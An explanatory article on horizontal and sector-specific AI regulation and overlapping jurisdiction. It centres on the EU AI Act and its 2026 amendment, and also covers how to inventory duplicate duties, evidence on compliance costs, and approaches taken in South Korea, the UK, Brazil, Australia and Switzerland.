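# Horizontal and sector-specific regulation of AI, and how to handle overlapping jurisdiction

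## What horizontal and sector-specific regulation mean

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. A horizontal rule applies to AI itself, regardless of the field. A sector-specific rule governs one field, such as banking or medical devices, including its use of AI. Many states do both, so one firm may have to answer to several laws and authorities for the same software. This is overlapping jurisdiction, and officials who draft AI law have to decide how much of it to allow and how to manage it.

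Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells it to three customers in the European Union. A hospital supplier builds it into software that reads patient notes and suggests a diagnosis, a bank uses it to score loan applicants, and a robot maker puts it in a factory arm that takes spoken instructions and works next to people. The model sometimes drops negations, so "no history of heart disease" becomes a history of heart disease, "no missed payments" becomes missed payments, and "do not move" becomes an order to move. Who may inspect the model, and under which law?

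A medical device inspector can examine the diagnosis software, a bank supervisor can examine the lending, and a machinery inspector can examine the robotic arm. Each would find what looks like a local defect, and none of them ordinarily deals with the company that trained the model all three use.

### Two kinds of rule, often side by side

A rule's subject determines whether it is horizontal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies legal instruments by subject, regardless of who issued them, because a body with a mandate for one sector can still write a rule about AI in general. Data protection law is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the EU's horizontal frameworks because it too applies in every field. But the GDPR's subject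 is personal data, and it applies to an AI system only through the data the system handles.

Pure cases of either approach are hard to find. Schwab and colleagues read 101 instruments from twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Twenty-five of the instruments governed a single sector, and those held 97 of the 382 provisions the team recorded. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one such instrument. This count understates how often jurisdictions combine the two approaches, because it leaves out banking and product laws that apply to AI software without mentioning AI.

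*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the United Kingdom as relying on existing sector regulators and South Korea as having a comprehensive AI statute. The two are often treated as opposites, but South Korea also has AI guidelines for financial firms, and the United Kingdom has a good deal of guidance and strategy alongside its two binding sector statutes. Taiwan has two sector statutes in force and a non-binding horizontal risk framework.

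### Four places to put a duty

A legal duty can attach at four layers between the company that trains a model and the person who applies for a loan.

The model is the trained network before anyone has turned it into an application. Duties at this level fall on its developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks and go into many products) sets some of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer following the code must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who gives independent assurance.

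The AI system is the application that someone builds on one or more models, such as a bank's scoring tool. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and its duties typically cover data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The finished product is the whole machine, such as a robot arm with its motors and emergency stop, and its maker has to show that it is safe before selling it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. For example, a bank that scores borrowers with AI will have to assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights.

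A firm can be in several layers at once. The bank is both provider and deployer if it builds the scoring tool itself. A firm can also change layers without noticing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a buyer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

The faults an inspector can find depend on the layer being regulated. Training sets a model's capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues point out that nobody can see these capabilities fully from a single application. The dropped negation is a fault in the model, but whether it injures a worker depends on whether the arm has a stop that works independently of the model. An inspector has to examine the arm to learn that, so a duty at one layer is a poor substitute for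 a duty at another.

### Three kinds of overlap

Two laws can cover the same conduct. The diagnosis software, for example, falls under both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. A chart by Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU AI Act*, lists some two dozen general and about forty sector-specific EU laws that the AI Act mentions. Fifteen of the sector-specific laws concern product safety and seven concern finance. Most of the listed laws apply alongside the AI Act without contradicting it.

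Two authorities can cover the same conduct. The bank's scoring tool falls under the bank's financial supervisor and, because it uses applicants' personal data, the data protection authority. A single law can also divide oversight of one firm between authorities. Since July 2026 the AI Office, a body inside the European Commission, has had sole charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If the same developer builds the same model into a medical device, national authorities oversee the device, because the law excludes regulated products from the AI Office's sole charge.

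Two procedures can deal with the same facts, which can mean two approvals before a sale, or two incident reports or two sets of penalty proceedings after an accident. For example, the amended AI Act prohibits certain AI-made intimate images, and making them may also be a crime. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore reminds member states of *ne bis in idem*, the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same facts.

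These overlaps have different remedies. A rule that gives one law priority may leave two authorities enforcing it, and merging the authorities does not help a manufacturer who still has to submit two files.

### How the EU AI Act fits together

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most elaborate attempt so far to combine the two approaches in one statute. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) traces the Act's origins to EU product-safety law, which largely explains why the Act concentrates on what firms put on the market and on checks before they do so.

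The Act's top tier consists of practices it prohibits in every sector. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

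Next come high-risk AI systems, which carry the Act's heaviest ordinary duties. A system can become high-risk by two routes.

A system must meet two conditions to qualify through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. It must be a safety component of a product that one of those laws covers, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body, before the product goes on sale. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines use household gas appliances to illustrate what counts as a safety component. Software that optimises combustion counts if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy, but software that only learns when a household wants the heating on does not. The Omnibus added much the same distinction to the Act.

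The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses that includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. A system on the list can be exempt if it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, however, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the bank's scoring tool is not exempt.

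Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the AI requirements come from the sector's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the robot maker will find its main technical AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus also added an equivalence clause, which lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for Section A products where product law already protects people equally well.

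The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter because product law starts from a product's intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers of models that carry systemic risk have further duties.

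The chapters apply from different dates. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (operative text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

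Here is how this applies to the company with the faulty model and its three customers, assuming device law requires an outside check of the diagnosis software, as it usually does for such software.

| Firm | Law that governs its AI | Likely inspector | Start of the AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Hospital supplier | Medical device law and the AI Act together (Section A) | Outside assessor before sale, national device authority afterwards | 2 August 2028 |
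| Bank | AI Act (Annex III), with banking and data protection law | Financial supervisor and data protection authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Robot maker | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | National machinery authority | Through the Machinery Regulation |

The developer already has duties under the Act, but its customers' high-risk duties do not start for another one or two years. Until then, the three customers must mainly follow the sector and data protection law that would apply without the Act.

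### What a good arrangement has to do

The Omnibus's preamble says supervisors should aim to avoid overlaps and "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". That is a reasonable first test, but an arrangement in which supervisors do very little could also pass it, so other tests are needed.

One question is whether the arrangement leaves gaps, or risks that no law or authority covers. Gaps are easy to miss in a country with many regulators. Schwab and colleagues found that duties to report AI incidents mostly use triggers from older regimes, such as a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction. If a serious AI failure causes none of these, there may be no duty to report it.

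Regulation can also fail in the opposite way, by duplicating work. Duplication is better judged by how many times a firm must prove the same fact than by how many laws apply to the firm. Two authorities may both be worth having if they check different things about the diagnosis software.

Contradictory orders are rarer and more serious. The amended Act lets the AI Office order a firm under its supervision to retain data, and a data protection authority can order the erasure of personal data. A firm that received both orders about the same records could obey only one, and it would not know which unless someone had already decided which order took precedence.

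Expertise is a hard test to apply because knowledge and power often belong to different bodies. A bank supervisor understands lending but may know little about language models, while specialist AI bodies often lack enforcement powers. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, 31 had been set up specifically for AI. Only four of those had enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that existed only in a bill.

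AI changes quickly, so a law may describe outdated technology. The EU's horizontal approach has handled this badly. The Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for the technical standards that high-risk systems need, and according to the European Parliament, the bodies missed two deadlines. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. Sector regulators can move faster because they can write to firms they already supervise. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed about Chile made this argument for sector regulators, but conceded that their approach is less democratic.

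The last test is whether regulation reaches the model supplier, and sector-specific rules have a weak record on this. Of the 97 sector provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 25 applied to providers. Only four called for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of those was enforceable.

These tests conflict. Giving the bank's supervisor sole charge of AI in lending would remove most of the duplicated work and the risk of contradictory orders, but it would leave nobody in that sector with the power to question the company that trained the model.

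## Finding the overlaps and deciding which to keep

Before officials can weigh these tests against each other, they need to know which duties overlap. The usual tool is an inventory, a table that sets each duty in one law beside similar duties in other laws. Few overlaps are deliberate. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports the view of SAP, the German software company, that they arise partly because separate European Commission units draft laws with their own aims and coordinate too little.

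### Building the inventory

The inventory lists individual duties, because a list of laws would not show which requirements overlap. The bank that scores loan applicants falls under the AI Act, banking law and data protection law, but it may not have to do anything twice. For each duty, the official records who must act, what harm the duty guards against, what triggers it, what document or test the firm must produce, and who checks the result.

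The official then pairs duties that address the same harm or apply to the same party, and labels each pair. A pair is duplicate if the same firm has to prove the same fact twice for the same purpose. It is complementary if the two duties guard against a harm in different ways, and contradictory if a firm cannot obey both. The official uses "missing" for a harm that no duty covers.

Here is part of an inventory for the bank, assuming it built the scoring tool itself and so has the duties of both provider and deployer.

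| Duty in the AI Act | Nearest duty elsewhere | Whom it protects | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a quality management system | Banks' internal governance rules | Users of the system; the bank's customers | Duplicate, and the Act largely accepts the banking rules |
| Manage the AI system's risks | National rules on bank risk management | Applicants; the bank and its depositors | Looks duplicate, partly complementary |
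| Assess effects on fundamental rights | Data protection impact assessment | Applicants in both cases | Partly duplicate |
| Design the system so that staff can oversee it | Applicant's right to human involvement in automated decisions | Applicants in both cases | Complementary |
| Test for bias, which can require sensitive data | Strict limits on using sensitive data | Applicants in both cases | Possibly contradictory |
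| None found | None found | Other users of the same model, if the bank finds a fault in it | Missing |

The second row shows why it matters which harm a rule is meant to prevent. German banks already manage the risks of their models under national supervisory rules called MaRisk, so the paperwork under both sets of rules looks much the same. But MaRisk mainly protects the bank and its depositors. If the model misreports "no missed payments" as missed payments, the applicant loses the loan, while the bank loses one good customer and may never notice. An official who compared only the documents might delete the duty that protects the applicant.

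An official could not have found the harm in the last row by comparing laws, because no law mentions it. To find it, the official has to trace a failure through the products and ask at each step who would have to notice it and whom they would have to tell. The model's developer must keep firms that build on the model informed of its limitations. But the bank has no obvious duty to tell the developer about a fault it finds, unless the consequences are serious enough to be a reportable incident, so the robot maker may never hear of it.

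Practitioners can suggest pairs of rules that a lawyer would miss, although the official still has to check them against the statutes. For example, interviewees told Hacker and colleagues that medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product can carry the CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU law), whereas the AI Act seemed to them to require the mark first. If they are right, that pair is contradictory.

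### Two published inventories

The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned the fullest public example, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* by Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025). The study compares the AI Act with nine sets of digital and product rules, using legal analysis and desk research. Each annex entry names the articles on both sides, classes the pair as an overlap, gap or inconsistency, describes the problem and proposes a remedy.

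The annex has 25 entries for the first seven sets of rules, which run from the GDPR to the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Fourteen are overlaps, six are gaps, two are a mixture and three are inconsistencies, so outright contradiction is fairly rare on paper. All three inconsistencies involve the GDPR. The first is the sensitive-data conflict in the table above. The second is that breaking the AI Act can weaken a firm's legal ground for using personal data. The third is that the two laws divide supervision differently between national and EU bodies. For most entries, Graux and colleagues recommend joint guidance, shared templates or a protocol between authorities, all of which leave both duties in place.

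The annex's labels are too broad to decide what to delete. "Overlap" covers the two impact assessments a bank may have to write about the same loan applicants, which is close to duplication. It also covers human oversight, where the AI Act regulates the design of the system and the GDPR gives the individual a right. In another entry, the overlap is an opportunity, because regulated data-sharing services under the Data Governance Act could help a firm manage its training data.

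The word "gap" is also used for different things. One gap is that a person's right to erasure is hard to carry out once a model has been trained on their data, so the law exists but may not work. Another is that the AI Act's official test environments, called sandboxes, give firms no relief from the GDPR. Some firms would like that relief, but its absence doesn't leave anybody unprotected.

An inventory also goes out of date. The annex describes the Act as it stood in 2025. A month after the annex came out, the Commission proposed wider permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, according to *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), another study for the Parliament. An official would have to check the annex's entry on such data, and the matching row in the bank's table, against the amended Act.

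*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, Philipp Hacker's 2024 study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, starts from industries instead of the AI Act's articles. It covers finance, health care and cars, alongside data protection and the EU's law on online platforms. Starting from industries makes it easier to see where an overlap will cause problems. In health care, for instance, contradictory requirements fall on an approval system that is already strained.

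Hacker also found that the Act handles one overlap well. It counts a bank's existing rules on internal organisation towards its quality management requirement, provided they meet EU standards. He thinks the Commission and national supervisors could do much the same in other sectors through implementing rules and guidance, without reopening the Act. The European Banking Authority has since mapped its own field against the AI Act in a similar way.

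Both studies are based on reading legal texts. They can show that two duties look alike, but not how often a firm does the work twice, what that costs, or whether the second check is worth having.

### When a second supervisor helps

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that governments can make themselves more reliable by having agencies overlap, just as engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by including spares. Administrators have long treated duplication as waste, but if one agency has sole charge of a problem, nobody else is placed to catch its mistakes. Overlap only helps if the agencies fail independently of each other.

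Suppose a supervisor misses 20% of the dangerous defects in diagnosis software. A second supervisor, working independently and just as carefully, will miss 20% of the defects the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

People may check less carefully when they know somebody else is also checking. If two supervisors rely on each other and each misses half of the defects, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which is worse than one careful supervisor who misses 20%. Two supervisors do better than the careful one only if each misses less than the square root of 0.2, or about 45%, of the defects.

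Two careful supervisors can also miss the same defects. Suppose both rely on the manufacturer's own test results, and the manufacturer never tested sentences with negations. If this hides 15% of all defects from both supervisors, and each independently misses another 5%, adding the second supervisor lowers the miss rate only from 20% to about 15.3%. The second supervisor can catch most of the other 5% but none of the hidden 15%.

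A second supervisor can also increase the number of sound products rejected. If either supervisor can block a product, and each independently rejects 5% of sound products, together they reject 9.75%. All these percentages are invented for illustration, and an official would need to replace them with figures from real inspection records.

The arithmetic applies only where both supervisors look for the same defects. A device inspector and a data protection authority look for different defects, so their overlap provides little redundancy in Landau's sense.

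The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), treats overlaps as a design choice that a legislature may make on purpose. Two agencies with the same task may compete, which gives each a reason to gather information and makes it harder for either to drift from what the legislature wanted. The opposite choice, which Gersen calls underlapping jurisdiction, leaves part of a problem to no agency.

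Competition between agencies can also turn into disputes over jurisdiction. Several South Korean agencies enforce digital law, and they have both coordinated and clashed in the past. The country's new AI statute gives them more to coordinate on or dispute.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, focuses more on managing overlap than on eliminating it. It describes shared authority as a common feature of American government and sets out tools for handling it, including duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and coordination by the White House. Freeman and Rossi generally prefer these tools to merging agencies, since a merger can destroy the expertise that made separate agencies useful.

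Coordination is in tension with Landau's condition, though, because two supervisors become less independent the more they agree on in advance. A reasonable compromise is for them to share the firm's documents while each runs some of its own tests and reaches its own verdict.

### What overlap costs firms

The best large-scale evidence on costs comes from the United States, where Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, studied what happens to companies when several federal agencies oversee one issue. One of their examples is climate disclosure, which concerns both the financial markets regulator and the environmental regulator.

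Kalmenovitz and colleagues took the proposed rules, final rules and notices published between 1994 and 2019 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. They used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to sort the material into 100 topics. They then estimated each company's exposure to each topic, and used those estimates to estimate its exposure to fragmented oversight.

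Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that regulatory fragmentation raises companies' costs, lowers their productivity, profitability and growth, and deters new firms from entering an industry. The version they published in *The Journal of Finance* adds that small firms become more likely to leave. Inconsistency between agencies accounts for more of this than repetition does. A related study of takeovers, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, also links fragmentation to higher overheads and to more disagreement among analysts about a firm's future earnings.

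These findings cover costs to firms but not any harm the extra agencies prevented, so they cannot show that overlap is a net loss to the public. The measure is also based on the topics agencies write about, and two agencies can write about the same topic while checking different things. The data end in 2019, before any of the AI laws discussed here existed.

Hacker and colleagues asked European organisations about the AI Act. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, nearly all 38 to 55 minutes long, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose participants to cover companies of different sizes and industries as well as civil society groups, and two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

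N26, an online bank, said there was "more or less 90% overlap" between the Act's conformity assessment and the part of MaRisk that covers models. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a German medical software firm, said only human oversight was really new. SAP expected that it would probably often have to report the same incident under several laws. But SAP also preferred one EU law to 27 national ones, since a horizontal law can remove overlaps too. Civil society groups worried more about losing protection in the name of simplification.

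Interviews like these are useful for learning what kinds of duplication firms expect and why, but they cannot show how common it is. N26's 90% is one bank's rough impression of how similar the requirements are, and it doesn't measure how many hours the bank would spend repeating work. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, so all the firms were forecasting. They also knew that the Commission was preparing to amend the Act, which gave them good reason to stress the burden. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study, and co-author Robert Kilian has served on its board.

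### Where the €600,000 came from

When negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move machinery to Section B, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE said this would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs" (*AI omnibus*, 2026). That would be a large overlap if the estimate is correct.

The press release gives its source as *European AI Standards* by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 organisations about the technical standards under the AI Act. Their section on compliance costs gives no such total. It reports separate estimates from different firms:

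- about €100,000 a year for dedicated compliance staff, plus 10–20% of managers' time, from AI providers
- more than €200,000 for certification, from one medical technology company
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year in total, from companies in legal technology

A footnote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece by DIGITALEUROPE's director general (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), shows how the figure was calculated. It adds €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The operations amount is the top of the legal technology range, and the certification amount is one medical company's estimate. These two largest amounts come from different firms, and neither comes from machine makers. If the legal technology companies had already counted their compliance staff, the figure also counts staff twice.

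DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter from the day before, breaks the same €600,000 down differently, into staff, certification and 10–20% of managers' time, with no separate item for operations. Managers' time would then have to account for roughly €300,000. This implies a management payroll of between €1.5 million and €3 million, which is a lot for a small firm.

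The word "duplicative" is the bigger problem. In March both the letter and the opinion piece presented the €600,000 as the initial cost of complying with the AI Act, but by May it was presented as the cost of complying twice. A cost is duplicative only if the firm already pays for the same thing under another law, but the 2025 estimates cover the AI Act as a whole. Moving machinery to Section B will not save the full amount, since machine makers will face AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation.

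Other estimates are lower. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says the same 2025 study found costs starting at about €200,000 a year for small firms. The joint letter also cites the Commission's 2021 assessment, which put the initial cost at up to €319,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost estimates, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 (CEPS 2021). It noted that only firms without such a system would pay the full amount. Medical device makers must already have one. The firms with the most overlap may therefore need to spend the least, as long as the authorities accept their existing systems.

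Some of these sources have an interest in a high figure. DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would save money, and the joint letter, whose signatories include the trade bodies for machine tools and medical technology, asked for the same move to Section B that machinery later got. The interests behind the 2025 study are more mixed. Kilian sat on the board of the German AI Association, whose members benefit from lighter rules, but he also ran CertifAI, which tests AI systems and so benefits from demand for compliance. Ebel also worked at CertifAI, and Jäck worked for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, and some of the costs are surely real.

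Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned it after looking at the compliance work. The case shows that paperwork can stop a useful safety product. But one of the burdens listed, a data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR, so moving machinery between sections of the AI Act would not have removed that requirement.

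For a proper estimate, a researcher would take one product, list the tests and documents each law requires for it, price them, and count only those the firm has to produce twice. The inventory already contains most of that list.

### Choosing what to keep

Contradictions should probably be resolved first. A firm cannot comply with two incompatible duties however much it spends, and the American evidence suggests that inconsistent rules cost firms more than repeated ones. The remedy is a rule that settles which duty prevails.

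A duplicate check is worth keeping if it could catch something the first would miss. If both supervisors read the same file and run no tests of their own, one of the checks can be dropped. If they would test the product differently, it makes more sense to merge the paperwork and keep both. Some of the firms interviewed wanted something close to this, with somebody still checking the AI. Tiplu wanted its existing assessor to add the AI Act's requirements to its checklist, and N26 wanted the items MaRisk lacks, such as human oversight, added to it.

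Complementary duties should normally stay, although the firm may be able to reuse its evidence. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė distinguish changes that only remove repeated work from changes that alter the level of protection. Letting the bank write one document for both impact assessments would only remove repeated work, but dropping its duty to manage risks to applicants because it already manages risks to itself would alter the level of protection. They also advise the Parliament to ask for evidence on each major amendment, including the savings for each type of firm, which would have been a good test of the €600,000 figure.

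Missing duties are the easiest to neglect because the cost estimates come from firms, which notice when they have to do something twice but have little reason to complain about a duty they do not have. It is worth dealing with these rows before deleting anything, since a duty that looks redundant may be the only partial protection against a harm that no law addresses directly. For example, if the bank's quality system is the only place where anyone would record that the model drops negations, an official should find out who reads those records before deciding that the system is redundant.

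## Choosing where AI duties sit: countries compared

Once officials know which duties to keep, they have to decide which law should contain them. Australia's government set out three options in a September 2024 consultation paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The paper proposed ten duties, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Parliament could write them into each existing law, pass a framework law that existing regulators would apply in their own fields, or pass one AI act for the whole economy.

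A single AI act imposes the same duties on hospital suppliers, banks and robot makers, and on industries that nobody thought of when it passed. The drawback is that the duties have to be general enough to fit all of them. Officials can tell that the duties fit poorly when regulators keep issuing guidance on what the act means in their field, or when industries start winning exemptions.

Sector law can set more precise duties. Device law can require clinical evidence, and banking law can require reasons for refusing a loan. But lawmakers have to notice a problem separately in each sector and then find time to legislate. When they don't, the rules become uneven. For example, dropped negations can be a known hazard in hospitals while nobody has considered them in lending.

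When sector supervisors apply a common core of rules, the definitions and basic duties stay the same across sectors, and each supervisor works out what they require in its own field. This only works if the supervisors have the powers and staff to apply the core, and if somebody can settle their disagreements. Otherwise, two supervisors will interpret the same words as covering different systems, or the core will remain a policy document that nobody enforces.

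### The European Union and South Korea: one act

The EU passed a single AI law for all sectors partly to stop its member states from passing 27 different ones. The AI Act's preamble lists among its aims a uniform legal framework for the single market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act for a member of the European Parliament, told a London conference that by treating every sector in a similar way "you miss the opportunity to make the regulation specific enough" (Hersey, 2024, *EU AI Act to lead to period of legal uncertainty*). Zenner also expected a couple of hundred national authorities to end up enforcing the Act, and doubted that the European Central Bank would welcome instructions from the AI Office about finance. EU legislators have since accepted part of this criticism by moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach and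 adding the equivalence clause.

Enforcement has barely started. The AI Office's powers to penalise developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, along with the Act's transparency duties (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). The high-risk duties are still at least a year away.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Framework Act (also called the AI Basic Act) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is much narrower than the EU's AI Act. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), it regulates three things: "high-impact" AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency about generative AI. Officials called the safety duties for the most advanced systems a world first. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for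 five months.

Both laws use the amount of computation that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), to identify the most powerful models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and also requires that the model be state of the art and its potential harm severe enough. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model between the two thresholds falls into the EU's top class but not South Korea's. Its developer would therefore have to do extra safety work under the EU's law but not under this part of South Korea's.

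One ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, enforces the Korean Act. When it published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, it announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is also postponing most investigations during 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has opened a help desk and issued guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the government's preparations before the Act took effect as insufficient.

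A South Korean bank that builds its own tool to score loan applicants might escape the duties in the country's AI Basic Act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won explained this possible gap at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. The Act's duties fall on businesses that "provide" AI. The bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could argue that it is neither a developer nor an operator under the Act. It might then have no duty to tell applicants that AI assessed them, and applicants who don't know that can hardly contest the result. Kang said the legislature should rule out this reading, though she did not say it is correct. The EU avoided the problem by treating firms that build AI systems for their own use as providers.

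This is a gap in a law that was supposed to have none. A financial supervisor would probably not leave the same gap, because its authority comes from the bank's licence. Kang raised other doubts, such as whether high-impact AI includes software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically. Korean industry has similar worries about the high-impact criteria, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

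South Korea is now adding sector-specific detail to its general act. In August 2026 the government published non-binding ethics principles, which it plans to follow with checklists for individual sectors (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). In November, ZDNet Korea reported that the National AI Strategy Committee had decided to amend existing laws first when it needs new AI rules.

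### The United Kingdom: common principles without a statute

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government left AI oversight to existing regulators. It asked them to apply five shared principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions) within their existing powers. The principles have no legal force. Ministers argued that rigid new legal duties could hold back innovation.

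Speed was another reason for Britain's sector approach. At the same conference where Zenner spoke, Mark Durkee, a British technology official, said that regulators who know no AI act is coming have to get on with writing their own guidance. Hersey reports that Durkee conceded the sector approach does not naturally suit "huge-scale" general-purpose models. Durkee also expected the British and European approaches to look much alike in practice, because both would rely on the same standards and assurance methods.

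The government elected in 2024 promised a law for developers of the most powerful models, which would have dealt with the weakness Durkee described. By July 2026 Schwab and colleagues could find no such law. They found 44 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in sixteen British instruments, but only twelve of the provisions were binding. All twelve are in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Online Safety Act 2023, and none places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only those that companies choose to submit.

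### Brazil: a coordinator and sector regulators

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. Sector regulators would apply the bill's duties in their own fields, and the national data protection authority would coordinate them and cover fields that have no regulator. In principle, this avoids the bluntness of a single enforcer without leaving gaps between sectors.

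The design leaves important details for later, including the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which sector authorities would have to set. A hospital supplier and a bank could therefore face different deadlines for the same fault. A data protection authority would also have to build expertise in AI risks that have little to do with personal data, such as a robot arm that misreads an instruction.

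*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November 2026, so none of this has been tried. General bills tend to attract all kinds of disputes about the technology. This one would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, which has little to do with how to divide supervision.

Brazil's sector bodies have meanwhile gone ahead, with three binding instruments in force that deal with general-purpose AI in criminal law, the courts and elections. Together they contain 18 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the twenty-jurisdiction study except the EU. The instrument from the council that governs Brazil's courts is the only sector instrument in the study to cover risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, but it applies only to the courts' own use of AI. A Chamber committee has approved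 a separate bill on consumers' rights, which includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

### Australia and Switzerland: a general act considered and declined

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia's government dropped the idea of a general AI act and decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, advised by a new AI safety institute. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had argued that year for pausing the proposed mandatory duties until reviews had found where existing law fell short, and for using AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

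That argument is reasonable, and is essentially the case for making an inventory first. But each regulator reviews its own law, so a fault that spreads from one model into three industries may not look like a gap in any of them. By July 2026 Australia had 45 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, more than any other non-EU jurisdiction in the study, but all the binding ones were in sector instruments. One of these, an online safety standard, binds the supplier of an internet service but not the developer of the model behind it.

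Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, reached a similar decision in February 2025. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, amend sector laws where necessary, and limit cross-sector rules to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It said it wanted to make Switzerland a stronger place for innovation while protecting rights and public trust. It asked for draft legislation by the end of 2026.

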